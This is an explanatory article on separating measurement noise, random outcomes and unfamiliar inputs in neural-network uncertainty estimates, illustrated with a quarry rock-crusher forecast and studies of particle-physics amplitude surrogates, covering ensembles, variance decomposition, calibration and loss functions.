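# Separating noise, random outcomes and unfamiliar inputs in the uncertainty of neural networks

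## Three sources of prediction error

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far a prediction may be off. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, and by default it returns only an answer, such as a temperature, a diagnosis or a share price. Someone who has to act on the answer usually also wants a confidence indicator, a second number that shows how far to rely on that particular prediction. An average error rate can't replace it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient, who cares much more about the reliability of her own test result than about the test's reliability across all patients.

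Prediction errors have different causes, which require different remedies. An inaccurate gauge needs to be replaced, a partly random process requires a safety margin, and a human may have to take over if the training data never covered the situation. Many methods therefore try to estimate the uncertainty from each source separately, though researchers still disagree about how well this can work.

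### What a network learns

The operator of a rock crusher in a quarry wants to forecast the load on its drive shaft, in kilonewtons, one minute ahead. Sensors record the shaft speed, the feed rate and the temperature of the bearings. Each training record pairs a set of readings (the input, x) with the load that a gauge measured a minute later (the label, y). The network starts with random parameters and computes a prediction for every record. A loss function, such as the squared error, measures how far each prediction is from its label, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. After many rounds, the network is a function that predicts a load from any set of readings, including readings that appear in no record.

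Under squared error, the best such function returns the average load for the given readings, which doesn't show how much the load varies around that average. A predictive distribution does show this. It consists of the probabilities that a model gives to the possible outcomes for one input. If the question is whether the crusher will overload, the network outputs a probability for "overload" and one for "no overload". For the load itself, engineers often give the network two outputs, a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and training fits both to the records.

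### Why a forecast misses

Suppose the network forecasts 10 and the gauge later shows 13.

The gauge may be wrong, and the true load may be 10.5. Error in the recorded inputs or labels is noise, and the speed sensor and the thermometer also add some.

It is also possible that the load really was 13, because a large boulder happened to drop in during that minute. The load might be 9 in the next minute, at the same speed, feed rate and temperature. A stochastic target is an outcome that varies even when the inputs are exact.

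Prediction error can also come from an out-of-support input, which lies in a region where the training data has few or no examples. For example, a quarry might run its crusher at a speed that no training record covers. The network still returns a number, because it computes an output for any input, but it does so without training data to support it.

Most of the literature divides uncertainty into two kinds rather than these three. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the two with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who doesn't know Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

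Noise and the stochastic target both count as aleatoric uncertainty, and out-of-support inputs count as epistemic. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, likewise class instrument errors as aleatoric and out-of-distribution inputs as epistemic. The list of three leaves out another epistemic source, model uncertainty, which is the doubt that finite data leaves about which function fits. Even at an ordinary speed, several different functions fit thirty nearby records about equally well, so model uncertainty exists inside the training region as well as outside it.

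| Source of the miss | In the crusher | Usual term | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The gauge shows 13 at a true load of 10.5 | Aleatoric | A better instrument |
| Stochastic target | A boulder drops in | Aleatoric | Nothing, unless someone measures the cause |
| Model uncertainty | Several curves fit thirty records | Epistemic | More records of the same kind |
| Out-of-support input | A speed that no record covers | Epistemic | Records from that speed |

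The last two rows differ only in degree, since records thin out gradually towards the edge of the training region. He et al. concede that their own categories overlap here. The terms are also used inconsistently. Many writers call all epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty", but Hüllermeier and Waegeman use that term only for uncertainty about which type of model to choose, and call the uncertainty due to finite data "approximation uncertainty". Physicists also distinguish statistical from systematic uncertainty, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, treat as separate from the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic. A systematic error may be a detector's intrinsic noise (aleatoric) or a missing correction in the theory (epistemic).

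Uncertainty is usually classed as aleatoric if more examples of the same kind cannot remove it, and epistemic if they can, but this test gives the wrong answer for out-of-support inputs. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, and the first region gives no information about it. More examples from the first region therefore don't reduce the uncertainty about the second, however many there are, but a single example from the second region removes it. Similarly, if the crusher has a bearing that might seize above 1,500 revolutions a minute, records at 1,000 cannot show whether it will, but one run at 1,600 could.

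Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes. Model uncertainty, as defined above, belongs to the first part, and uncertainty about out-of-support inputs belongs to the second. It is therefore safer to think of aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes for every input.

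Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty may not matter if a system has to answer immediately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that a forced decision depends on the total uncertainty, regardless of its source. The distinction is useful when the system can decline to answer or collect more data. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which labelling the items with the highest epistemic uncertainty improved a classifier more than labelling random items did, while adding items with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

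### Several predictions for one input

A single network gives one function and doesn't show how many others would have fitted the data as well. An ensemble gives some indication of this by training several networks, say five, on the same task from different random starting parameters. The networks end up close together where the data constrain the function, but they can differ elsewhere, and people read their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues describe how particle physicists in the NNPDF collaboration also fit each network to its own resampled copy of the data, so that the spread reflects random variation in the sample too. Ensemble members are known to sometimes collapse onto similar functions and understate the uncertainty. "Repulsive" ensembles add a penalty during training that pushes the members apart.

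Dropout is an alternative that takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. At every training step, the software switches off a random share of the network's internal units, originally to stop the network from depending too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on at prediction time, each pass runs through a different random part of the network, so fifty passes produce fifty slightly different predictions for the same input.

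Ensembles and dropout both approximate a Bayesian calculation that takes too much computation to do exactly. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed setting, and its predictive distribution averages over all possible settings. The members of an ensemble, or the passes with dropout, act as a few samples from the distribution over parameters.

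### Splitting the variance

Let each network predict a mean m and a variance v for the same input, and let M be the average of the means. Pick a network at random and then draw an outcome y from its predictive distribution. The distance of y from M has two legs:

y − M = (y − m) + (m − M)

Square both sides and average. Within one network the average of (y − m)² is v, so over all networks it is the average of the v's. The average of (m − M)² is the variance of the means. The cross term, 2(y − m)(m − M), drops out, because within any one network y − m averages to zero while m − M stays constant. What remains is the law of total variance:

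total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

The average predicted variance serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of the means as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Five networks forecast the crusher's load for two inputs, and every network predicts a variance of 4 each time.

| Input | Predicted means | Average | Predicted variance | Disagreement | Total |
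|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 9, 15, 7, 15 | 10 | 4 | 19.2 | 23.2 |

For the familiar input, the squared distances from 10 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. They add up to 2, and dividing by the five networks gives 0.4. For the unfamiliar input, they are 36, 1, 25, 9 and 25, which add up to 96 and give 19.2. (Haußmann and colleagues also divide by the number of networks. Dividing by one less, as statisticians do for small samples, would give 0.5 and 24.) The average forecast is 10 for both inputs, so an operator who saw only that number would treat them alike. The typical error, the square root of the total, is about 2.1 for the familiar input and 4.8 for the unfamiliar one. For the familiar input, 91 per cent of the total is predicted variance, and more records of the same kind would hardly narrow the forecast. For the unfamiliar one,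 83 per cent is disagreement, which is a reason to slow the machine down or collect records at that setting.

### The counterpart for classes

Classes such as "overload" and "no overload" have no natural mean or variance, so the usual measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With logarithms to base 2 it is 1 bit for an even chance between two classes and 0 for certainty. Let p be one network's probabilities and q the average over all networks. Then

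entropy of q = average entropy of the p's + mutual information

The derivation mirrors the one for variance. Since q is the average of the networks' p's, −Σ q log q equals the average over networks of −Σ p log q. Writing −log q as −log p + log(p/q) splits this average into two parts. The −log p part gives each network's own entropy. The log(p/q) part gives Σ p log(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its average over the networks is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network, which is zero when all networks give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more.

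If all five networks give a 50 per cent chance of overload, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. If their outputs are 90, 90, 50, 10 and 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent and the total 1 bit, but the average entropy is only 0.58 bits and the mutual information is 0.42. Haußmann and colleagues point out that average entropy is an exact measure of aleatoric uncertainty only if each network's probabilities are accurate. If a network's probabilities are closer to 50 per cent because it fits the data badly, the average entropy rises and some epistemic uncertainty is counted as aleatoric.

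*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the equation "total = aleatoric + epistemic" in machine learning to Yarin Gal's work of 2016, and finds that writers have since used each word for several incompatible quantities. *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one of which gives an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement between the models, as in the formulas above, but close to minimal if measured by how many models remain plausible.

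### What agreement can hide

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive both splits from a single theorem. It gives the variance formula when the loss is squared error and the entropy formula when the loss is the logarithm of the probability. The theorem also contains a third term, the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Neither formula includes this term, and nobody can compute it without knowing the truth. If all five networks predict 10 and the real average load is 14, the disagreement is zero but the missing term, under squared error, is (14 − 10)² = 16. This happens under misspecification, when no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. Networks with the same design share its limitations, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is right.

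The size of the disagreement also needs careful interpretation. For networks that fit their training data exactly, the case nearest to an ordinary ensemble, Young derives a formula in which the disagreement comes entirely from the random starting parameters. The engineer chooses the scale of these parameters, and doubling it quadruples the disagreement. By this account, the contrast between 0.4 and 19.2 is informative because both come from the same five networks, but 19.2 does not measure anything in the quarry. The predicted variance of 4 at the unfamiliar input is no more reliable, because the networks had no records there to learn it from.

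A small regression example by Haußmann and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared four methods, including a Bayesian network and a repulsive ensemble, on a curve with training data from only part of its range. All four gave intervals of about the right width inside that range, but their intervals became unreliable once the test included points beyond it. One toy curve proves little about large networks, and later work has tested the formulas much more rigorously on problems where the true uncertainty is known.

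### Why one label per input cannot separate noise from chance

The formulas divide aleatoric from epistemic. They do nothing to divide the aleatoric part into noise and stochastic target, and with ordinary training data nothing can. Write the recorded load as y = s + e, where s is the true load and e the gauge's error, independent of s and zero on average. For a given input,

variance of y = variance of s + variance of e

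A variance of 4 in the records can come from a steady machine and a poor gauge (1 from the machine + 3 from the gauge), an erratic machine and a good gauge (3 + 1), or an erratic machine and a perfect gauge (4 + 0). If both parts follow bell curves, the recorded loads have the same distribution in all three cases, so no network can distinguish them, however many records it has. Errors in the inputs also add to this variance. If the load rises by 2 for each extra tonne a minute of feed, and the true feed rate scatters around the sensor's reading with a standard deviation of 0.5, the input error adds (2 × 0.5)² = 1.

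Outside information can separate the gauge's error from the load's own variation. If the maker's certificate gives the gauge's error variance as 1, the load's variance is 4 − 1 = 3. Without a certificate, the quarry can mount a second gauge of the same type on the shaft and read both at the same moment. The true load cancels in the difference between the readings, so the variance of the difference is twice the error variance of one gauge. A value of 2 again gives 1 for the gauge and 3 for the load. Running the crusher twice at the same settings doesn't separate the two, because every run brings a new load along with a new error. The two-gauge method also fails if the gauges drift together, because the shared error cancels in the difference and is wrongly counted as variation in the load.

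The split matters in practice because it determines how much a better gauge would help. A perfect gauge would reduce the recorded variance from 4 to 3 if gauge noise contributes 1, and to 1 if it contributes 3.

For human labels, several annotators per item serve the same purpose as the second gauge, as in medical imaging. Gruber and colleagues criticize the many projects that then keep only the majority vote, which discards the extra labels' information about uncertainty. Annotators aren't quite like gauges, though, because they differ in reliability and bias, and estimating those differences takes many labels from each person.

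### The statisticians' objection

Gruber and colleagues, a group of statisticians in Munich, doubt that two categories of uncertainty are enough. They start by strictly defining aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Even then, the boundary depends on which inputs are recorded. A die roll is random to anyone who records nothing about the throw, but someone who could measure the hand, the table and the spin could predict it. Haußmann and colleagues add that, on the standard account of quantum mechanics, no extra measurement makes radioactive decay predictable.

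The problem arises in ordinary data when a variable is omitted. Suppose the crusher's own variance of 3 comes from two kinds of rock in equal shares, and nobody records which kind is being crushed. Soft rock gives an average load of 9 with variance 0.5, and hard rock an average of 11 with variance 3.5. The average variance within a kind is 2 and the variance between the two averages is 1, which add up to 3. A hardness sensor would let the model predict the difference between the averages, which otherwise looks like chance. By the definition, the variance of 1 is therefore aleatoric only while the sensor is missing. Without the sensor, the model predicts a variance of 3 for both kinds of rock. This is too high for soft rock and too low for hard rock, where the overloads occur.

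Wrong labels can shift the predicted probability as well as widen the spread. If the true chance of overload is 10 per cent and clerks mislabel 5 per cent of overloads and 5 per cent of other cases, a perfectly trained network learns a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14 per cent. More records with the same mistakes make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 10 per cent. Equal error rates cancel out only when the two classes are equally likely. Missing data can also shift the prediction. If 20 per cent of minutes bring an overload and the data logger crashes in half of those, overloads make up 0.10 out of 0.90, or 11 per cent, of the surviving records.

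Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It includes out-of-support inputs, but it can also occur when the inputs are familiar. For example, a worn bearing can raise the load at familiar readings, and five networks trained on last year's records will agree on last year's load. Gruber and colleagues give an example from surveys, where experts assign job descriptions to standard occupations. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57 per cent of the jobs, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71 or 84 per cent, depending on the institute. A model that learns one institute's habits will apply them to another institute's data, and no unusual input will reveal the mismatch.

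They conclude that the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is "not universally valid" as an account of the total. They also reject the common view that the choice of model doesn't matter when networks are flexible, because flexibility can't make up for variables that nobody recorded. Alamri and colleagues mention recent defenders of the dichotomy, who blame the current mathematics instead. The objection seems strongest against anyone who treats the split as a fact about the world. If the list of inputs and the way the data comes in are fixed, the variance of the outcome given those inputs is a definite quantity, and it makes sense to ask how well a method estimates it, but this condition doesn't hold under shift.

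### How to check an uncertainty estimate

Nobody observes the true uncertainty of a single real forecast, so the checks work on many forecasts at once.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, overload should occur in about 20 per cent of the minutes for which its forecast probability is 20 per cent.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals or sets, and it should be 95 per cent for 95 per cent intervals. It is normally an average over all inputs, so intervals that are too wide for soft rock can make up for intervals that are too narrow for hard rock.

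A proper scoring rule scores the whole predictive distribution against the outcome, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes coded as 0 and 1. Lower is better. In a two-class toy problem, Haußmann and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.063 for a single network and 0.060 for an ensemble of ten. The standard deviation across repetitions was 0.009, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

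AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases. For a confidence indicator, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Multiplying every uncertainty by a hundred does not change it. A high AUROC therefore supports using the indicator to decide which forecasts a person should check first, but it does not show that the stated intervals have the right width.

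## Measurement noise of known size in particle physics

To check whether a method estimates noise correctly, researchers need data in which only noise can make the labels for the same input differ. Particle physics can provide such data. For any particle collision, the theory gives a number, the scattering amplitude, that determines how likely a particular outcome is. Amplitudes are calculated, so the same input always gives the same value. If a researcher adds random errors to the amplitudes, those errors are the only noise in the data, and their size is known. Records from a crusher don't allow this check, because with one label per input, researchers cannot separate the gauge's error from variation in the load itself.

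Physicists train networks to approximate amplitudes because simulations of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, need enormous numbers of them. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained network approximates an amplitude in microseconds, while calculating it can take minutes or even hours. These physicists would not use such a network without a reliable estimate of its error.

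### The variance output and its loss

The idea of giving a network two outputs, a mean m and a variance v, goes back to Nix and Weigend in 1994. No record contains a label for the variance, so the network has to infer it from the size of its own errors. Training looks for the means and variances under which the recorded labels are most probable, assuming that they scatter around m in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). This amounts to minimizing the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is, up to a constant,

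loss = (y − m)² / 2v + ½ log v

The first term penalizes errors, but less where v is large. The second term stops the network from making v large everywhere. If the prediction misses by 3, the loss is 4.5 at v = 1, about 1.6 at v = 9 and about 2.3 at v = 100. The best v for a single record is its squared error, here 9, and the best v for many records with similar inputs is their average squared error.

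*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped make this loss standard in deep learning. Kendall and Gal's network estimated the distance to the scene at each pixel of a photograph. They took the variance output as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread between dropout passes as epistemic uncertainty. They trained the network on a quarter, a half and all of a set of outdoor images. From the smallest training set to the largest, epistemic variance fell by more than half, while aleatoric variance hardly changed. Epistemic variance rose again on photographs of indoor rooms, which the network had not trained on.

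The two components should behave this way, but that doesn't show that the aleatoric estimate was the right size, because nobody knew how noisy the distance labels were.

### Recovering noise that the researchers added

Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, knew the true noise because they added it themselves. They used 1.1 million simulated collisions in which two gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, produce two photons and another gluon. The inputs were the particles' energies and momenta, which are exact in a simulation. They added a random error to each amplitude in the training data, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 10 per cent of the amplitude.

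The table gives the median standard deviation the networks predicted, as a percentage of the amplitude. The first two are ordinary networks with one and three hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output). The third is an ensemble of networks designed for particle collisions. These networks treat particles of the same type alike, and their inputs include combinations of the momenta that are the same for every observer.

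| Noise added | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers | Specialized ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 0.62 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.77 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.1 | not reported |
| 10 | 12.2 | 10.4 | not reported |

The three-layer network estimates the noise well when it is 2 per cent or more. For smaller noise its predictions level off at around half a per cent, which is the error it makes on noise-free data. The variances of independent errors add, so Bahl and colleagues subtract the square of this error from the square of the prediction and take the square root. For 0.5 per cent noise, this gives √(0.77² − 0.56²) = 0.53 per cent. The specialized networks hardly need this correction. It requires a second training run on noise-free data, which someone with a real instrument doesn't have, and it fails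 for the one-layer network, which predicts a smaller error at 0.5 per cent noise than at zero.

The median can be correct even when the error bars are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others, so the physicists also checked the individual error bars. For each test point, they calculated a "pull", which is the prediction minus the noisy label, divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the error bars are right, the pulls follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whereas error bars that are too wide put the pulls closer to 0. The pulls had the right distribution for both a single network and a Bayesian network at every noise level shown, including zero.

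Without noise, the ensemble's pulls were too narrow. Averaging the members' predictions had reduced the error, but the ensemble's error bar was still the average of the members' error bars, which described the larger error of one network. Multiplying every error bar by a single fitted factor of 0.27 largely corrected this.

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble cannot replace a variance output as a measure of noise. When Bahl and colleagues trained an ensemble on squared error alone, its members differed by about 0.7 per cent without noise and by only 1.0 per cent with 5 per cent noise. Each member averages over the noisy labels and arrives at a similar average, so their disagreement reflects little of the noise.

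The study also repeated Kendall and Gal's test with the Bayesian network, using data with a known noise level. At 5 per cent noise, the spread between sampled networks fell towards zero as training data increased, while the variance output levelled off at the size of the noise. With little data, the variance output also depended on the size of the training set. On the full data, the Bayesian version of the specialized network also understated the spread by about a factor of two, while the ensemble estimated it correctly.

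### A variance output without any noise

The first row of the table is evidence against treating the variance output as a measure of noise. The data contained no noise and no stochastic target, yet the one-layer network predicted an error of 5 per cent. The predicted error fell to 1.0 per cent with two layers, to 0.38 per cent with five or six, and to about 0.005 per cent with the specialized design. It shrank by a factor of about a thousand on the same data, and all of the predicted error came from the networks' failure to fit the amplitude.

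Bahl and colleagues call the variance output "systematic" uncertainty and note that computer scientists would call it aleatoric. Beccatini, Maltoni and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes*, reject the label "aleatoric" when the targets are exact. They argue, correctly by the definitions used here, that all deviations must then be epistemic, and that the variance output mixes the effects of limited data, imperfect training and a network that cannot represent the function.

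Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, write the mixture down as a sum:

predicted variance ≈ bias² + noise variance + variance from imperfect training

Bias is the part of the error that all networks of the same design share. If the label noise is 1 per cent and the other two contributions are 0.5 per cent each, the predicted standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 1.2 per cent. For data from a real machine, the sum would include a fourth term for the stochastic target. A variance output therefore measures noise only if the network fits well and the target itself isn't random. The physicists could establish that the network fits well by trying better ones, and the theory implies that the target isn't random, but the quarry's operator can't be sure of either.

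Adding members to an ensemble reduces the variance from imperfect training but not the bias. In the 2025 study, the average error fell as the ensemble grew and then levelled off at about 0.005 per cent. The bias was clearest in networks with a single layer of 32 units, which all overestimated large amplitudes. Neither averaging these networks nor training them ten times longer helped, but larger networks had much less bias.

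Misfit also needn't follow a bell curve. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (Bahl, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that the error bars were too wide for collisions that produce a Z boson and one gluon, and only slightly too narrow with more gluons. The paper explains this with the central limit theorem. More particles mean more inputs, and an error that sums many independent contributions is closer to a bell curve. Error bars can be accurate on much harder problems. *MadNIS at NLO* (2026) reports calibrated pulls for amplitudes that span more than 15 orders of magnitude.

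### Why a hard example can look noisy

So far the misfit came mostly from networks that were too small, but the loss can also cause misfit in a network that is large enough. At each step, training shifts the mean in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is (m − y)/v. Because the slope is divided by v, records with a large predicted variance have little influence on the fit.

If an easy record has an error of 0.1 and a hard one has an error of 3, and v has already adjusted to the squared error in both cases, the slope is 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the easy record and 3/9 = 0.33 for the hard one. Training therefore corrects the already good prediction thirty times more strongly. The hard record keeps its large error, so v stays large, which keeps the slope small. Bahl and colleagues (2025) describe this as a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

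The same property is useful if the label really is noisy, because training then puts less weight on an error that the network cannot predict, and Kendall and Gal presented it as an advantage. But the loss depends only on the size of the error, so an error of 3 from a bad gauge has the same effect as an error of 3 from a curve that the network hasn't learned yet.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a loss called β-NLL, which multiplies each record's loss by v^β and treats this factor as a constant during training. The slope for the mean becomes (m − y)/v^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and setting β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would.

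| Loss | Slope at an error of 0.1 | Slope at an error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (β = 0) | 10 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β = 1 | 0.1 | 3 |

Seitzer and colleagues report that a suitable β largely solved the problem in their illustrative example. Across a range of other tasks, it considerably improved the accuracy of the mean and the likelihood of the labels, and made the results less sensitive to the training settings.

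Another remedy keeps the likelihood but has the network output m/v and −1/(2v), the natural parameters of the Gaussian, instead of m and v. The slope of the loss with respect to the first output is then m − y, without the division by v. The 2025 amplitude study tested this. On noise-free data, the original loss gave the most accurate predictions, followed by plain squared error and then the natural parameters. With 5 per cent noise everywhere, the two likelihood versions performed about equally and squared error was worse than both. The risk from the feedback described above therefore depends on the data, and for these amplitudes the original loss seems to have done more good than harm. Bahl and colleagues suggest that natural parameters may help when the noise differs between regions, but this comparison didn't test that.

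Engineers can also train the mean and the variance separately. They fit the mean with squared error, freeze it, and train a second network to predict the size of the remaining errors, so the variance doesn't influence the fit of the mean. Bahl and colleagues used a related scheme for their ensembles, with an extra network that predicts the error of the ensemble's average. They trained it alongside the ensemble because this made training more stable. Without noise, the extra network's error bars were much better calibrated than the average of the members' error bars. With noisy data, both were well calibrated, since all members share the same label noise and averaging their predictions doesn't reduce it.

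In noise-free ensembles of about a hundred members or more, the pulls started to gather around −1 and +1, which happens when the predicted standard deviation equals the actual size of each error. So little randomness was left that the extra variance network was fitting the ensemble's bias point by point. Separate training protects the mean, but it does not reveal what caused the remaining errors.

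### Noise and missing data in one region

Numerical errors in real amplitude calculations tend to occur in particular regions, for example near the energy at which a new particle can appear. The 2025 study imitated this by adding noise only to collisions whose products had a combined mass close to 200 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of mass in particle physics). The ensemble's variance output rose inside this window and fell back outside it, almost exactly as it should, even when the window extended only 1 GeV to either side. When the noise instead increased steeply towards 200 GeV, ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential regression all overestimated the error within 5 GeV of the peak. Evidential regression estimates both kinds of uncertainty with one network, which outputs a distribution over possible means and variances.

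Bahl and colleagues then removed all training data within 40 GeV of the same point, without adding any noise. Only the epistemic estimate should respond to such a gap. In the ensemble, this estimate is the disagreement between members, and it rose only inside the gap. The Bayesian network's epistemic estimate rose over the whole mass range, and evidential regression showed no response. The variance output of both the ensemble and the Bayesian network also rose in the gap, so missing data appeared partly as noise. The predictions remained good because the amplitude hardly changes across the gap, and a steeper function would have been a harder test.

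Dubey and colleagues also found regional errors when they tested 68 per cent intervals for amplitudes with a Z boson and one gluon. With 1 to 5 per cent noise in the training data, the overall coverage was right. Without added noise, the Gaussian intervals were too wide overall. They contained the true amplitude every time at masses below about 200 GeV, but were too narrow in some regions above 600 GeV, where they contained it less than half the time.

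A standard correction, conformal prediction, rescales the intervals using a separate calibration set. One version divides each error in that set by its predicted standard deviation and finds the value that 68 per cent of the results stay below. Multiplying the width of every interval by this value guarantees the right coverage on average for new data of the same kind, whatever the shape of the errors. Here it narrowed all the intervals, which improved coverage at low masses and worsened it at high masses. Dubey and colleagues therefore calculated a separate correction in each of ten mass windows, using 100 fresh exact amplitudes per window, and interpolated between them. Coverage then stayed close to 68 per cent until the data became too sparse to measure it.

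Some uses of a confidence indicator don't depend on where the error comes from. Beccatini and colleagues accept a network's amplitude only if its predicted error is below a set threshold. This sped up their simulations by a factor of up to 20 while keeping the resulting distributions accurate to about one per cent. Whether a large predicted error reflects noise or misfit doesn't matter here, because the exact calculation is available in either case.

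The source of the error also matters when physicists add up many predictions. If a hundred amplitudes each have an independent error of 1 per cent, the error of their average is 0.1 per cent, but if they share the same error, it remains 1 per cent. An error bar for each point doesn't show whether the errors are independent or shared. Beccatini and colleagues recommend ensembles or Bayesian networks because each sampled network gives a complete set of predictions whose errors can be added together.

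### Errors in the inputs

All these tests used exact inputs, which real sensors don't provide. Suppose a network f trained on exact inputs from a simulation receives a reading x + u, where x is the exact value and u is the error. For small errors, f(x + u) is approximately f(x) + f′(x)u, where f′(x) is the slope of the network's output at x. An input error with variance s² therefore adds f′(x)²s² to the variance of the prediction. If several inputs have independent errors, their contributions add up. The software can compute the slopes with the same procedure it uses for training.

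Bahl and colleagues (2025) apply the same approximation to their networks' output, the logarithm of the amplitude. An error of 0.001 in the logarithm corresponds to an error of about 0.1 per cent in the amplitude. They checked the terms that the approximation drops and found them negligible at their level of accuracy.

The formula can fail badly for larger errors on a curved function. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the slope is zero, so the formula predicts no added variance. But if the input error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the outputs average 0.25 and have a variance of 0.125. A safer method, which takes more computation, is to make many copies of the input, add a random error of the right size to each, run them all through the network and measure the spread of the outputs.

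Noisy inputs in the training data cause a different problem: they change the function that the network learns. Suppose the label is exactly twice the true input, the true inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor adds an error with variance 0.25. The sensor's error usually contributes to a very high reading, so the true input is on average only 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times the reading. The network therefore learns a slope of 1.6 instead of 2. Its variance output settles at 0.8, although the labels are exact and the target isn't random.

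These predictions are right for an operator who keeps using the same sensor. Adding the propagated input error would count that error twice. But if the operator installs a perfect sensor, the network will predict 1.6 for a true input of 1, when the correct answer is 2.

Errors-in-variables training tries to recover the original function. It treats the true input of every record as an unknown z and estimates it together with the network's parameters, by minimizing

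(y − f(z))² / 2σ_y² + (x − z)² / 2σ_x²

summed over the records, where σ_y² and σ_x² are the error variances of the label and the input. The second term keeps z close to the reading. In the straight-line example this recovers the slope of 2, at the price of one extra unknown per record, provided that the engineer knows how large the two error variances are relative to each other. The records alone don't contain this information. A slope of 2 with the noisy sensor and exact labels gives the same distribution of records as a slope of 1.6 with a perfect sensor and a label variance of 0.8.

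## Random outcomes in machine control and weather forecasting

Suppose an outcome is either +1 or −1 with equal chance, even for someone who knows the inputs exactly. A network that outputs a mean and a variance will learn a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both numbers are correct, but the bell curve they define peaks at 0, which never occurs, and puts 38 per cent of the probability between −0.5 and 0.5.

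Researchers who develop control software use a toy problem called "wet chicken", in which a canoeist on a river earns more the closer he gets to a waterfall but has to start again if he goes over it. Near the edge, his next position is either close to the waterfall or back at the start. The average of these two positions is partway down the river, where he is unlikely to be.

### A random number as an extra input

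Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used a Bayesian neural network that can learn such outcomes. It computes

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where x stands for the recorded inputs, W for the network's weights (its parameters) and ε for a bell-curve error. The new element is z, a random number that the network receives as an extra input. Statisticians call z a latent variable because no record contains it. It stands for everything that affects the outcome but that the recorded inputs leave out, such as the hardness of the rock in the crusher.

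The network can transform z in any way, so the outcomes needn't follow a bell curve. To produce outcomes of +1 or −1, it only has to learn a steep step, such as a function that is −1 for z below −0.01, +1 for z above 0.01 and a straight line in between. If z has a variance of 1, over 99 per cent of draws give exactly +1 or −1, before ε adds its small error.

The weights also have a probability distribution, which represents ignorance about the function. Training infers which values of z could have produced each record's label and, at the same time, which weights are plausible given all the records. A new input has no label, so at prediction time z is again drawn from its original bell curve.

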